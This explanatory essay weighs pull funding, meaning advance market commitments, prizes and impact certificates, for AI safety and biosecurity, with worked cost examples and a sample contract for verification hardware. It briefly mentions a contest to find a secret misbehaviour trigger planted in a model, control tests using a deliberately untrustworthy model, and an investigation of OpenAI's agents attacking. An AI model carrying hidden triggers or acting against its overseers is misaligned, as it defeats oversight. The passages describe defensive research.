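Researchers can at least test forecasters on questions that have answers. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares forecasts with the results of a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of those with access to AI models to complete the three main tasks, but 5 per cent did, compared with 7 per cent of those who had only the internet.

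On written tests, forecasters have made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI. Most experts in the safeguards study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but a model had already done so by April 2025. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters gave AI models only a 7 to 20 per cent chance of reaching the scores they later achieved on three benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

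Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. After respondents learned the trial's result and saw each other's forecasts, the range narrowed and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. If a funder had been paying for a safeguard that removes a fixed share of this risk, the safeguard's value would have fallen by a third because of an unrelated study.

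A funder could use the same survey to combine measured outputs with forecasts. Respondents said they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7 per cent instead of 0.3 if AI raised the novices' success rate from 5 to 25 per cent in a repeat of the trial. The funder could then pay for a safeguard that brings the success rate back down to 5 per cent in a trial, and set the price beforehand using the difference of 0.4 percentage points. The developer's payment would depend on the trial result, and the funder would bear the risk that the forecasts were wrong.

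Forecasters also need a reason to be honest about questions that nobody can ever check. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that may end at random after any forecast and scores most participants against the last one. If a participant's probability is p and the last forecaster's is q, the score is

q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p),

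which is highest on average when p equals the value the participant expects q to have. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts, so a participant who trusts that person to use them well should report an honest belief. But if everyone shares the same mistaken assumption, the scoring rewards them for keeping it. A simpler scheme would settle an ordinary prediction market at its own final price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) sees little reason to expect that to work, because the price would be a bubble with no underlying value.

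Forecasts are therefore more useful for setting the price of a measurable output in advance than for deciding afterwards how much risk a project removed. Estimates made afterwards would also attract lobbying. Alexander worries that investors would try to influence the funders who judge their projects, as defence contractors do with the military.

### Investors profit from success and don't pay for harm

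The second problem would remain even if funders could measure results perfectly. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2022) argues that an impact market can finance a project that everyone expects to do harm.

Suppose a project costs $50,000. It has a 10 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 90 per cent chance of doing 50 units of harm, so its expected effect is

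0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 units.

Suppose a project costs $50,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of success. A retroactive funder pays $10,000 for each unit of good, which comes to $1 million if the project succeeds. An investor who pays the whole cost can expect to receive $100,000 on average, for a profit of $50,000. If the project does harm, its certificate is worth nothing, the same as if it had no effect, so the investor has no financial reason to care whether the harm is 50 units or 50 million.

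Ofer and Cotton-Barratt are most concerned about fields where well-meant work can do lasting damage. A researcher might publish dangerous information or run a risky virology experiment, and a campaign might intensify competition between AI companies. An AMC is less exposed to this problem because its specification can exclude unsafe products. It gives less protection against a laboratory accident at a firm that is still developing a product.

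Ordinary grants can also finance harmful projects, since one funder can back a project that all the others think is a mistake. But a grantmaker normally has to believe that a project will do good, while an investor in a certificate doesn't have to. Every ordinary funder has also passed over the projects that exist only because of an impact market, some for good reason.

A commenter under the post compared impact markets to limited liability, which protects shareholders from losses larger than their investment. Most countries accept that risk because it encourages people to start businesses. Another commenter replied that a harmful business usually stops growing and people can sue it. Neither check helps much when one experiment or publication can do permanent damage.

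The start-up Impact Markets proposed that funders pay for either the value a project could reasonably have been expected to produce when it started or the value it did produce, whichever is lower. In the example, the expected value is −35 and the value if the project succeeds is 100, so the funder pays nothing even if it succeeds.

This removes the profit if every funder follows the rule. But a certificate's price depends on the most generous buyer, and careful funders cannot lower it by refusing to buy. If each of ten possible funders has an independent 7 per cent chance of ignoring the rule, the chance that at least one pays is 52 per cent, just enough for the investor to expect a profit. Funders may also break the rule unintentionally, because a gamble that succeeded tends to look wiser in hindsight.

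A charity could also start with safe work, sell its certificate, and then move on to something dangerous. Denis Drescher of the start-up Impact Markets replied that a certificate covers only the project it describes. That is a good answer when the project is a research paper, but Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's concern still applies when the certificate covers a whole organisation, as impact equity does. Impact Markets itself thought that founding an organisation was a poor fit for its market.

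**Screening.** A market's operators can refuse to list dangerous projects. Impact Markets said it could hide or delete any certificate, limit resales and shut down the site. Drescher added that anyone with money and a large following could already offer rewards for dangerous work, and that long-running prize contests do not seem to cause catastrophes. A critic answered that other people's ability to do harm does not make a new market safer.

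Screening requires someone to judge projects in advance, which impact markets were supposed to make unnecessary. However, Alexander points out that spotting a project that might go badly wrong is probably easier than predicting which projects will succeed. The owners of a small, centrally run market website can screen the projects on it. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were especially worried about decentralised markets, which nobody could screen or close.

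**Negative prices.** An owner who can abandon shares in a harmful charity will not pay someone to take them, so the shares will not trade below zero, as Manifund suggests they could. Short selling, in which a trader bets that a price will fall, doesn't solve the problem either. The certificate in the example is worth $100,000 to investors, so a trader who sells it short at $60,000 should expect to lose $40,000.

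Prices can fall below zero only if owners are liable for the harm. One proposal is to make them post collateral, which they lose if the project turns out badly. In the example, collateral of about $56,000 would remove the expected profit. But suppose the project has a 90 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10 per cent chance of doing 2,000 units of harm. Its expected effect is −110 units, yet the investor expects a profit of $850,000. Because the investor would lose the collateral only one time in ten, it would have to be $8.5 million to remove that profit. Collateral therefore works worst for rare disasters, and a requirement that large would also deter many good projects.

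Another proposal is compulsory insurance. An insurer would assess the danger beforehand and set the premium accordingly, and a trusted panel would assess any damage afterwards. This would give someone other than the funder a reason to look for risks. But founders would have to buy the policy at the start, when few would be thinking of selling certificates, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

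**Keeping the proceeds charitable.** Manifund argues that investors who can only donate their profits will want to do good, and so will not back a project they expect to do harm. This is the strongest reply to the example, because the restriction excludes investors who are indifferent to the harm, but it does not help when donors are too optimistic. Someone who thinks the same project has a 40 per cent chance of success would estimate its effect at +10 units and might fund it in good faith. The most optimistic donor would also tend to offer the highest price.

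Restricting profits to charity therefore works best when combined with screening by people who do not stand to gain. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also want ordinary grants, rather than sales of credit, to pay for building impact markets, because the builders face the same temptation as other founders. They could sell the credit if their market succeeded and would owe nothing if it did harm.

### Collecting after the end of the world

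If everyone dies, nobody is left to buy a certificate or enforce a penalty. A purely financial investor can ignore this possibility when comparing investments, because all of them would become worthless. It matters more to a donor who is valuing a promise of future money. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction before the payment is due and, if humanity survives, a 30 per cent chance that AI will have changed the economy so much that money has little value. A promise of $100,000 is worth about $63,000 to that donor, even if the funder is certain to keep it.

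A funder could, for example, promise the owners of useful projects $10 million in ten years, on the explicit condition that no catastrophe has occurred by then. This would give the owners a financial stake in preventing disasters that courts and banks would survive. The condition would add no incentive to prevent extinction, because the funder could not pay after extinction anyway.

A project's owners also have only a small financial stake in making the world safer. If the project raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90 to 91 per cent, their expected payment rises from $9 million to $9.1 million, so only $100,000 of it comes from the added safety. The other $9 million depends on persuading the funder that the project was useful, which the funder still cannot learn from everyone's survival.

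Impact Markets' *Chaining Retroactive Funders* addresses a different problem, which is that investors may not be willing to wait until a project's value is clear. In its example, people can tell two or three years after a scientific paper is published whether anyone has read it, but most of its impact may become clear only after ten. An investor who expects to make ten times the original stake and could earn 30 per cent a year elsewhere will not wait longer than eight or nine years.

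In a chain of funders, one buys the paper's certificate at year three and sells it to another at year ten. If one project in five fails in between, Impact Markets suggests that the later funder pay 120 per cent of the earlier price. But the earlier funder needs 125 per cent to break even, or about 176 per cent if it wants 5 per cent interest a year.

The last buyer could be a company that has promised to spend part of its money this way if it becomes rich. The post gives the hypothetical example of cultured-meat start-ups that cannot yet afford all the research they need. They would promise to pay for it after a successful stock-market listing, when they could spare the money much more easily. An AI company could make a similar promise about safety research.

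A chain of funders shortens each funder's wait, but all of them depend on the last buyer. If investors stop believing in that buyer, the earlier funders lose their reason to buy. The start-up faced this problem when FTX, whose philanthropic fund had paid for the proposal, collapsed.

Manifund's most speculative suggestion is that a future superintelligent AI, if it shares human values, will gladly pay for the work that made it safe. The idea has some merit, because such an AI might be rich enough to reward everyone generously and much better than any current funder at working out who made a difference. It would also exist only if the most important safety work had succeeded or had not been needed.

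Nobody can sign a contract with a future AI that does not yet exist. By the time it does, the work will be finished, and paying for that work will not change what anyone did. This is a more extreme form of hold-up, because the buyer has made no promise and has no earlier purchases to judge it by. Even an AI that shares human values might prefer to spend its resources on people in need rather than on rewarding past work.

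If an investor sees a 50 per cent chance that such an AI is built and a 5 per cent chance that it would then pay, the investor needs a reward of 40 times the stake to break even. A superintelligent AI might be able to afford that, but in a world that rich, the extra money might do little for the investor or any charity. The idea could encourage someone who already wants to do safety work, but it will not help a charity pay its current salaries.

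### Commitments take time

Pull funding works only if the product is ready before the danger arrives. The table shows how long some earlier schemes took to produce a result.

| Scheme | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Warp Speed | Launch, May 2020 | First vaccine authorised, December 2020 | 7 months |
| Expanded British antibiotic subscription | Invitation to bid, August 2024 | Contracts expected to start, early 2027 | About 2½ years |
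| Gavi's Ebola agreement | Signing, January 2016 | Vaccine licensed, late 2019 | Nearly 4 years |
| Frontier | Launch, 2022 | 5 per cent of contracted tonnes delivered, October 2026 | More than 4 years |
| Pneumococcal AMC | Working group's report, 2005 | First rollout, December 2010 | About 5 years |
| Peterborough bond | Start of service, 2010 | Investors repaid, 2017 | 7 years |

If a danger has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any year, a scheme that takes seven months has a 94 per cent chance of delivering before it does. The chance falls to 59 per cent for a scheme that takes five years and 48 per cent for one that takes seven. An AMC that takes seven years would therefore have to achieve about twice as much as a grant that takes seven months to be equally worthwhile.

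The pneumococcal scheme took five years even though its vaccines were already close to market. A commitment to a product that nobody has invented would probably take much longer. AI may speed up the research, but much of the delay in these cases came from negotiating contracts, building factories, running trials and waiting for governments.

Funders also cannot easily tell how much time they have. A commitment timed to the forecasts in the safeguards study would have started too late, because AI matched the top virologists years earlier than most of the experts expected.

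The problem is less serious for dangers that persist. A better pandemic vaccine is still useful if it arrives after the next pandemic, because there will probably be another. But a safeguard for a single dangerous period in the development of AI may be useless if it arrives a year late.

When time is short, funders can choose products that are almost ready and pay for production in advance. Warp Speed did this, but had to add a lot of push funding. Funders can also agree on contracts and set money aside before an emergency. Gavi's Ebola agreement required Merck to have 300,000 doses ready within four months, long before the vaccine was licensed.

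A promise of future payment can also have an effect before anyone is paid. Most of the founders in Frontier's survey said its launch had influenced their decision to start a company, although few tonnes of carbon removal had been delivered by then. Impact equity could have a similar effect if donors trusted that later funders would buy it. Those funders could buy after one year instead of ten, but they would then be paying mostly for expected results, much as an ordinary grantmaker does.

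## Proposals for AI safety, tested against the precedents

In November 2026 Anthropic listed on the stock market at a value of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story, reports that its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, about $75 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that Anthropic expects to dedicate about a fifth of its shares to the public benefit altogether.

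The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, had a stake in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. Its grantmaking has since sped up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to December and has paid out several hundred million. One of its three programmes supports technical work to reduce the risks of AI. Paul Christiano, who first proposed impact certificates, joined its board in September, but the Foundation does not appear to have announced any plan to buy them.

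Much of the new money isn't available yet. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. The listing documents describe the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, according to 世界新聞網's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, which cites Fortune. Anthropic will own its Public Benefit Fund outright, so unlike a private foundation, the fund will not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year.

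The shares could also lose value. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but AI stocks fell, and in early November it raised about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, with more expected to follow (Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), citing Bloomberg). TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for scrutinising AI companies. A supplier could not safely rely on a revocable pledge of such shares when deciding to build a factory. To back an AMC, a donor would have to sell some of the shares and put the cash in trust.

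By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious grantmaking in AI safety, so the field is also short of people to spend the money. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had three people assessing more than $140 million of grants in 2025, or about $47 million each. At that rate, a field that received $4 billion a year would need about 85 grantmakers. This shortage is why several writers have turned to pull funding, though experts would still have to write the standards and check the results.

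### What people have proposed

The proposal most like the vaccine scheme is an AMC that would top up the price AI companies pay for safety tools. Suggested products include software for studying what happens inside a model, systems for outside audits, and secure computing clusters. Supporters argue that grantmakers and investors both neglect such products because they fall between research and ordinary business.

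The comparison with vaccines is imperfect because AI companies can afford almost any tool. If a company worth $1 trillion won't pay $100,000 for one, lack of money is not the reason. A top-up could still help where the tool mostly protects other people. Suppose the tool is worth $100,000 to the company but costs the supplier $250,000 per customer. Donors could pay the other $150,000 on behalf of everyone else who benefits. They would need to know that the company valued the tool at only $100,000, because it could understate that value to get a subsidy it didn't need.

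Another proposal is for donors to fund devices that let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones, either by committing to buy a set number or by offering a prize for a prototype that meets cost and quality requirements. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, has argued for fitting such devices to existing data centres. Companies could then keep serving customers if governments agreed to limit training.

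The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has a more detailed plan for the same field. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. IFP argues that rival countries are unlikely to accept limits unless each can check that the others are complying. With today's technology, such checks would probably require large-scale inspections or closing data centres. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on better methods.

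IFP wants industry and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to run prize competitions with philanthropists' money. The simpler prizes would go to anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as working out what kind of job a data centre is running from measurements like its power use.

A larger contest would give selected teams a research budget and a small cluster of AI chips each. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips. They could win prizes by breaking an agreement without being caught or by proving that another team had broken one. This addresses a weakness of ordinary prizes, which can reward a method that works well only until somebody has a reason to defeat it.

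The contest would combine push and pull funding because few entrants could afford the equipment. IFP says a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions.

The most ambitious proposal would start by setting prices for outcomes that make AI safer. Its sponsors would spend a few million dollars collecting ideas for these outcomes. They could then give experts play money to divide among the ideas, while lawyers and economists worked out which ones a contract could cover. If the experts put 12 per cent of the play money on one outcome and the real fund held $10 billion, the reward for that outcome would be $1.2 billion. Investors could finance teams working towards these outcomes in return for a share of any rewards.

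This would show which outcomes the experts value most, but not what they would cost to achieve, so a prize might be far larger than necessary. It would also require the experts to agree more than the judges of Scott Alexander's mini-grants did. One sample price is $80 million for an hour's meeting between an AI safety expert and the president, which anyone with access to the president could collect by arranging a useless conversation.

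Pull funding has some advantages specific to donors whose wealth comes from AI. If a donor's shares double in value before a prize is due, paying it takes half as many shares as a grant would have taken at the start, though it takes twice as many if the shares halve in value. By then, better AI models may be able to help judge the entries. Independent judges could also put some distance between AI company staff and researchers who would hesitate to accept their money directly. These advantages don't help if the work arrives too late to be useful.

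No funder appears to have signed an AMC for an AI safety product by early December 2026. The money already committed is mostly push funding. Coefficient Giving is on course to give away $2 billion this year, about half of it to global health charities. Its support for AI safety includes an ordinary grant of $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. The British government's Alignment Project offers grants, computing power and mentoring, according to ANI (2026). In 2025, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million for proposals on verification hardware rather than finished devices.

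### Which targets could support a contract

The earlier cases suggest four tests for a pull contract: whether the funder can write a standard, whether someone can check that it has been met, whether anyone wants to buy the product, and how easily a supplier could meet the standard without doing any good. The table applies these tests to seven possible targets. The last column is a judgement based on the other four.

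| Target | Can the standard be written? | Can it be checked? | Is there a buyer? | Can it be gamed? | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification hardware | For some devices | Mostly, by paying people to attack it | Only if a law or agreement requires it | By tampering | Prizes for prototypes, then an AMC |
| Security of model weights | For single components | Mostly, in the same way | AI companies | By stealing through another route | Bounties or a small AMC |
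| Audits | For the procedure, not for safety | In part | AI companies | Easily, by lenient auditors | Fees from an independent pool |
| Formal verification | Yes, as a theorem | Yes, by computer | Few | By proving something irrelevant | Prizes |
| Interpretability tools | For narrow tests | On models with planted flaws | Some AI companies | By tuning the tool to the test | Small, repeated prizes |
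| Alignment itself | No | No | Everyone, if it existed | Easily | Grants |
| Policy work | Rarely | The event, but not its value | None | Easily | Grants |

**Verification hardware.** Longview's request shows how specific a standard can be. It asked for a way to locate an AI chip to within roughly 100 to 500 km. Servers in known places send the chip a signal and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 5 milliseconds can be no more than 500 km away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot send it sooner than the distance allows. However, someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from another machine near the server, so the standard must cover key theft as well as timing accuracy.

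The standard also has to specify which adversaries the device must withstand. Longview thinks devices are most useful against owners who would cheat in secret but are afraid of being caught. An ordinary company can usually be checked without them, and a hostile government that doesn't mind being caught could probably defeat them. A seal that reliably shows tampering could therefore be enough, even if a determined attacker could break it.

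Demand is a harder problem. A data centre gains little from a device that restricts it, so most buyers would buy one only because a treaty or law required it. Shih, Song and colleagues argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could give the two countries more confidence in shared safety commitments. But a firm that develops the device today has to bet that the countries will make such commitments. Both countries would also need to trust that the manufacturer had not built in a way to spy on them.

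**Security of model weights.** AI companies already have a reason to protect the numbers that make up a trained model, since training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A funder could specify a device that limits how fast data leaves the machines holding them. If the weights take up 500 gigabytes, a thief would need about six days to copy them at 1 megabyte a second, and about 19 months at 10 kilobytes a second.

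That limit is easy to test, but a thief could use a different connection or carry off a disk. One suggestion is to reward whichever measure expert forecasters think most reduces the risk of theft. This would cover every route, but the payment would depend on the kind of estimate that forecasters often disagree about widely. A contract for one component is safer, as long as the funder doesn't mistake it for complete security.

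**Audits.** Audits have plenty of buyers. In September 2026 six leading technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, voluntarily pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. But the evaluators interviewed in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) said that test results are often little help in predicting how a model will behave in other settings. A contract can specify which tests an auditor runs, but it can't guarantee that a model that passes them is safe.

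A top-up could make matters worse. Unlike a country making a copayment for a vaccine, an AI company may choose an auditor for being lenient, and the subsidy would then go to that auditor. Donors would do better to pay into a pool and let an independent body assign the auditors for a fixed fee. There was a partial precedent in 2026, when researchers from Redwood and METR, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an attack by its agents. Philanthropy funds Redwood, but OpenAI chose whom to invite.

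**Formal verification.** A mathematical proof is the easiest product to judge, because a computer can check each step. The difficulty is choosing what to prove. For example, one could prove that a model never gives dangerous instructions if it refuses every request, but nobody would use that model. IFP suggests the narrower target of faster cryptographic proofs that a data centre ran the computation it claimed. A prize would suit this work because the funder can name a computation and set a maximum cost for proving it. An AMC would make sense later, if data centres needed such proofs regularly.

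**Interpretability tools.** Researchers can hide a flaw in a model and see whether a tool finds it. They could test methods of AI control in a similar way, by deliberately making a strong model untrustworthy and asking a weaker one to flag its harmful actions. Suppliers may, however, tailor their tools to the kinds of flaw that organisers tend to plant. Preferred methods also change quickly. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's activity into recognisable features, have lost favour, and a five-year commitment to buy them might have outlasted interest in them. Small annual contests with new secret tests would be easier to correct.

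**Alignment.** One idea is a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, paid only if a varied panel of experts agrees that alignment is solved. Clancy and colleagues observed that nobody can yet say what a verifiably safe AI system would be. A firm could not tell investors what it had to produce, and the panel might mistakenly approve a system that behaved well only in tests. The person who raised the idea doubted that one big prize at the end was the best approach, since progress is likely to come in many steps.

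**Policy work.** A funder can easily check that a law has passed, but not who deserves the credit or whether the law will help. Rewarding passage also encourages people to push through any law with the right title, however weak. American charities face legal limits on lobbying too. Grants let a funder support careful work on a bill that may fail for reasons outside anyone's control.

### Illustrative example: an AMC for verification devices

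The contract below, including its prices, is invented. It covers a sealed unit that fits onto an existing rack of AI chips and limits how fast the rack can exchange data with other racks. Large training runs need very fast links between many chips, while a single rack can often serve customers by itself. A well-chosen limit would therefore block most large training runs but barely affect ordinary service.

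To qualify, a unit must:

- fit a common type of rack without any change to the chips;
- slow ordinary service by no more than 5 per cent;
- keep traffic below the limit in every test;
- report whether the limit was kept and nothing else about the customer's work;
- erase its secret keys and record the event if anyone opens it.

**The judge.** A committee of engineers decides whether a unit passes. None of them may have a financial interest in an AI company or a chip maker. Donors whose wealth is in one AI company's shares should not set the limit either, since it could hurt some companies more than others. The committee hires two teams to attack sample units for twelve weeks, and the units must detect all 60 attempts to open them. If they really missed one attempt in twenty, the chance of such a clean record would be

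0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6 per cent.

Passing is therefore good evidence that the units miss fewer than one in twenty attempts of the kinds the teams tried, but much weaker evidence about methods nobody thought of.

**The fund, the top-up and the tail price.** Development costs $60 million and has a one-in-three chance of success. Each unit costs $12,000 to make, including its share of the factory, and the donors want 20,000 units. For the firm to break even on average, a success must earn it $180 million above its production costs. Data centres pay $12,000 a unit, which is also the tail price, and the donors add

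$180 million ÷ 20,000 = $9,000.

The $180 million fund is held in trust. At IFP's figure of $3 million a rack, the unit adds 0.4 per cent to the data centre's cost. Once the fund is spent, the firm must keep selling at the tail price for five more years.

The offer expires if no unit qualifies within four years, and the trustee returns the money for other charitable uses. If one qualifies, the offer lasts another four years or until the fund runs out. A shorter deadline would free the money sooner, but firms might doubt that they could finish in time. The donors would probably also have to lend teams racks for testing, because a promise of later payment does not give a small firm access to the equipment.

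Suppose a unit qualifies in the third year and a cloud company orders 4,000. The company pays the manufacturer $48 million. The trustee adds $18 million when the units are installed and, if they still pass inspection a year later, another $18 million. That leaves $144 million in the fund.

This calculation assumes that data centres will want the units. If the firm sees a 50 per cent chance that no law or treaty will ever require them, the top-up has to double to $18,000 and the fund to $360 million. The donors could guarantee the first 2,000 sales by buying those units for the fully verifiable data centre that IFP wants built. That would lower the necessary top-up only to about $16,400, but it would show whether the units worked together at a real site.

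If researchers learned to train large models over slow connections, the units would still meet the written standard but would no longer prevent training. The contract therefore lets the committee, but not the donors, suspend the top-up on new orders after publishing its reasons. The firm then gets six months to produce a better unit, and the trustee still pays for everything already delivered. Without such rules, the firm would face the kind of confusion over acceptance criteria that delayed VaxGen's anthrax vaccine.

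Suppose the committee ends the scheme after the first 4,000 units. The donors have spent $36 million on devices of little use, and the firm has earned $36 million instead of $180 million. If the firm thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of this, it can expect to be paid for 16,000 units on average. The top-up must then be

$180 million ÷ 16,000 = $11,250,

and the fund must hold $225 million. The donors' expected payment is the same as before, $60 million, allowing for the two-in-three chance that development fails. The right to stop paying for a bad standard therefore costs nothing on average in this example, but the donors have to set aside another $45 million to get it.

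### Prizes that have already been awarded

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, ran a well-known AI safety contest on "eliciting latent knowledge" in early 2022. This means getting a model to report information it has when people can't check the answer. In the Center's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. Viewers see nothing wrong, but the AI may have information that shows the diamond is gone. Entrants had to propose a training method that would make the AI report the theft.

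The judges tested each proposal by looking for a situation in which it would fail. This helps compare ideas, but failing to find such a situation doesn't prove a method is safe. The Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000. Nobody solved the problem, but paying for partial ideas got many people to work on it without the Center having to define a complete solution. However, its researchers had to read and answer every proposal.

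The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel built a secret trigger for misbehavior into a model, then offered $50,000 to people who could work out what the trigger was. Because they already knew the answer, they could check entries easily and didn't need an expert panel to estimate their value. The contest tested whether people could find a planted flaw, which may be easier or harder than finding one that arises in ordinary training.

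Written criteria don't help much if the judges can set them aside. XPRIZE, which runs large technology contests, changed the rules of one contest partway through, and many teams dropped out. Several finalists then met the objective criteria but failed a more subjective assessment, so XPRIZE awarded no grand prize. The teams were furious. A funder that plans further contests in a small field can't risk treating its entrants like that.

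Essay contests have been cheaper to run. The proposal for an AMC for safety tools was an entry in Manifund's 2026 contest, which offered $500 to the winner of each category plus a further prize. The idea that experts should price a list of outcomes came from an entry in Patel's essay contest, which asked what people would do if they ran the OpenAI Foundation. These contests are a reasonable way to find ideas and writers, and the newsletter ChinaTalk reportedly hired the winner of one as an editor. They do not show whether a larger prize would produce a working device.

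One experienced organiser thinks people who like prizes overestimate how much the prize money matters, and that it matters more to approach likely entrants directly, make it easy to take part and give quick feedback. The organiser contrasts Scott Alexander's book review contest, which regularly finds good writers, with Open Philanthropy's better-paid contests for new causes and criticism, whose results were less impressive. Another writer views such contests more favourably, counting about 200 good submissions in total from two that Open Philanthropy and GiveWell ran for about $100,000 each.

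Recruitment would be especially important for verification hardware. If only about 50 people work in the field, a larger prize will mostly increase their reward unless someone persuades others to join. The most useful recruits may be chip designers and security engineers who already have well-paid jobs and have never heard of the contest. IFP's plan to give teams hardware and a research budget would help them take part more than a larger final prize would.
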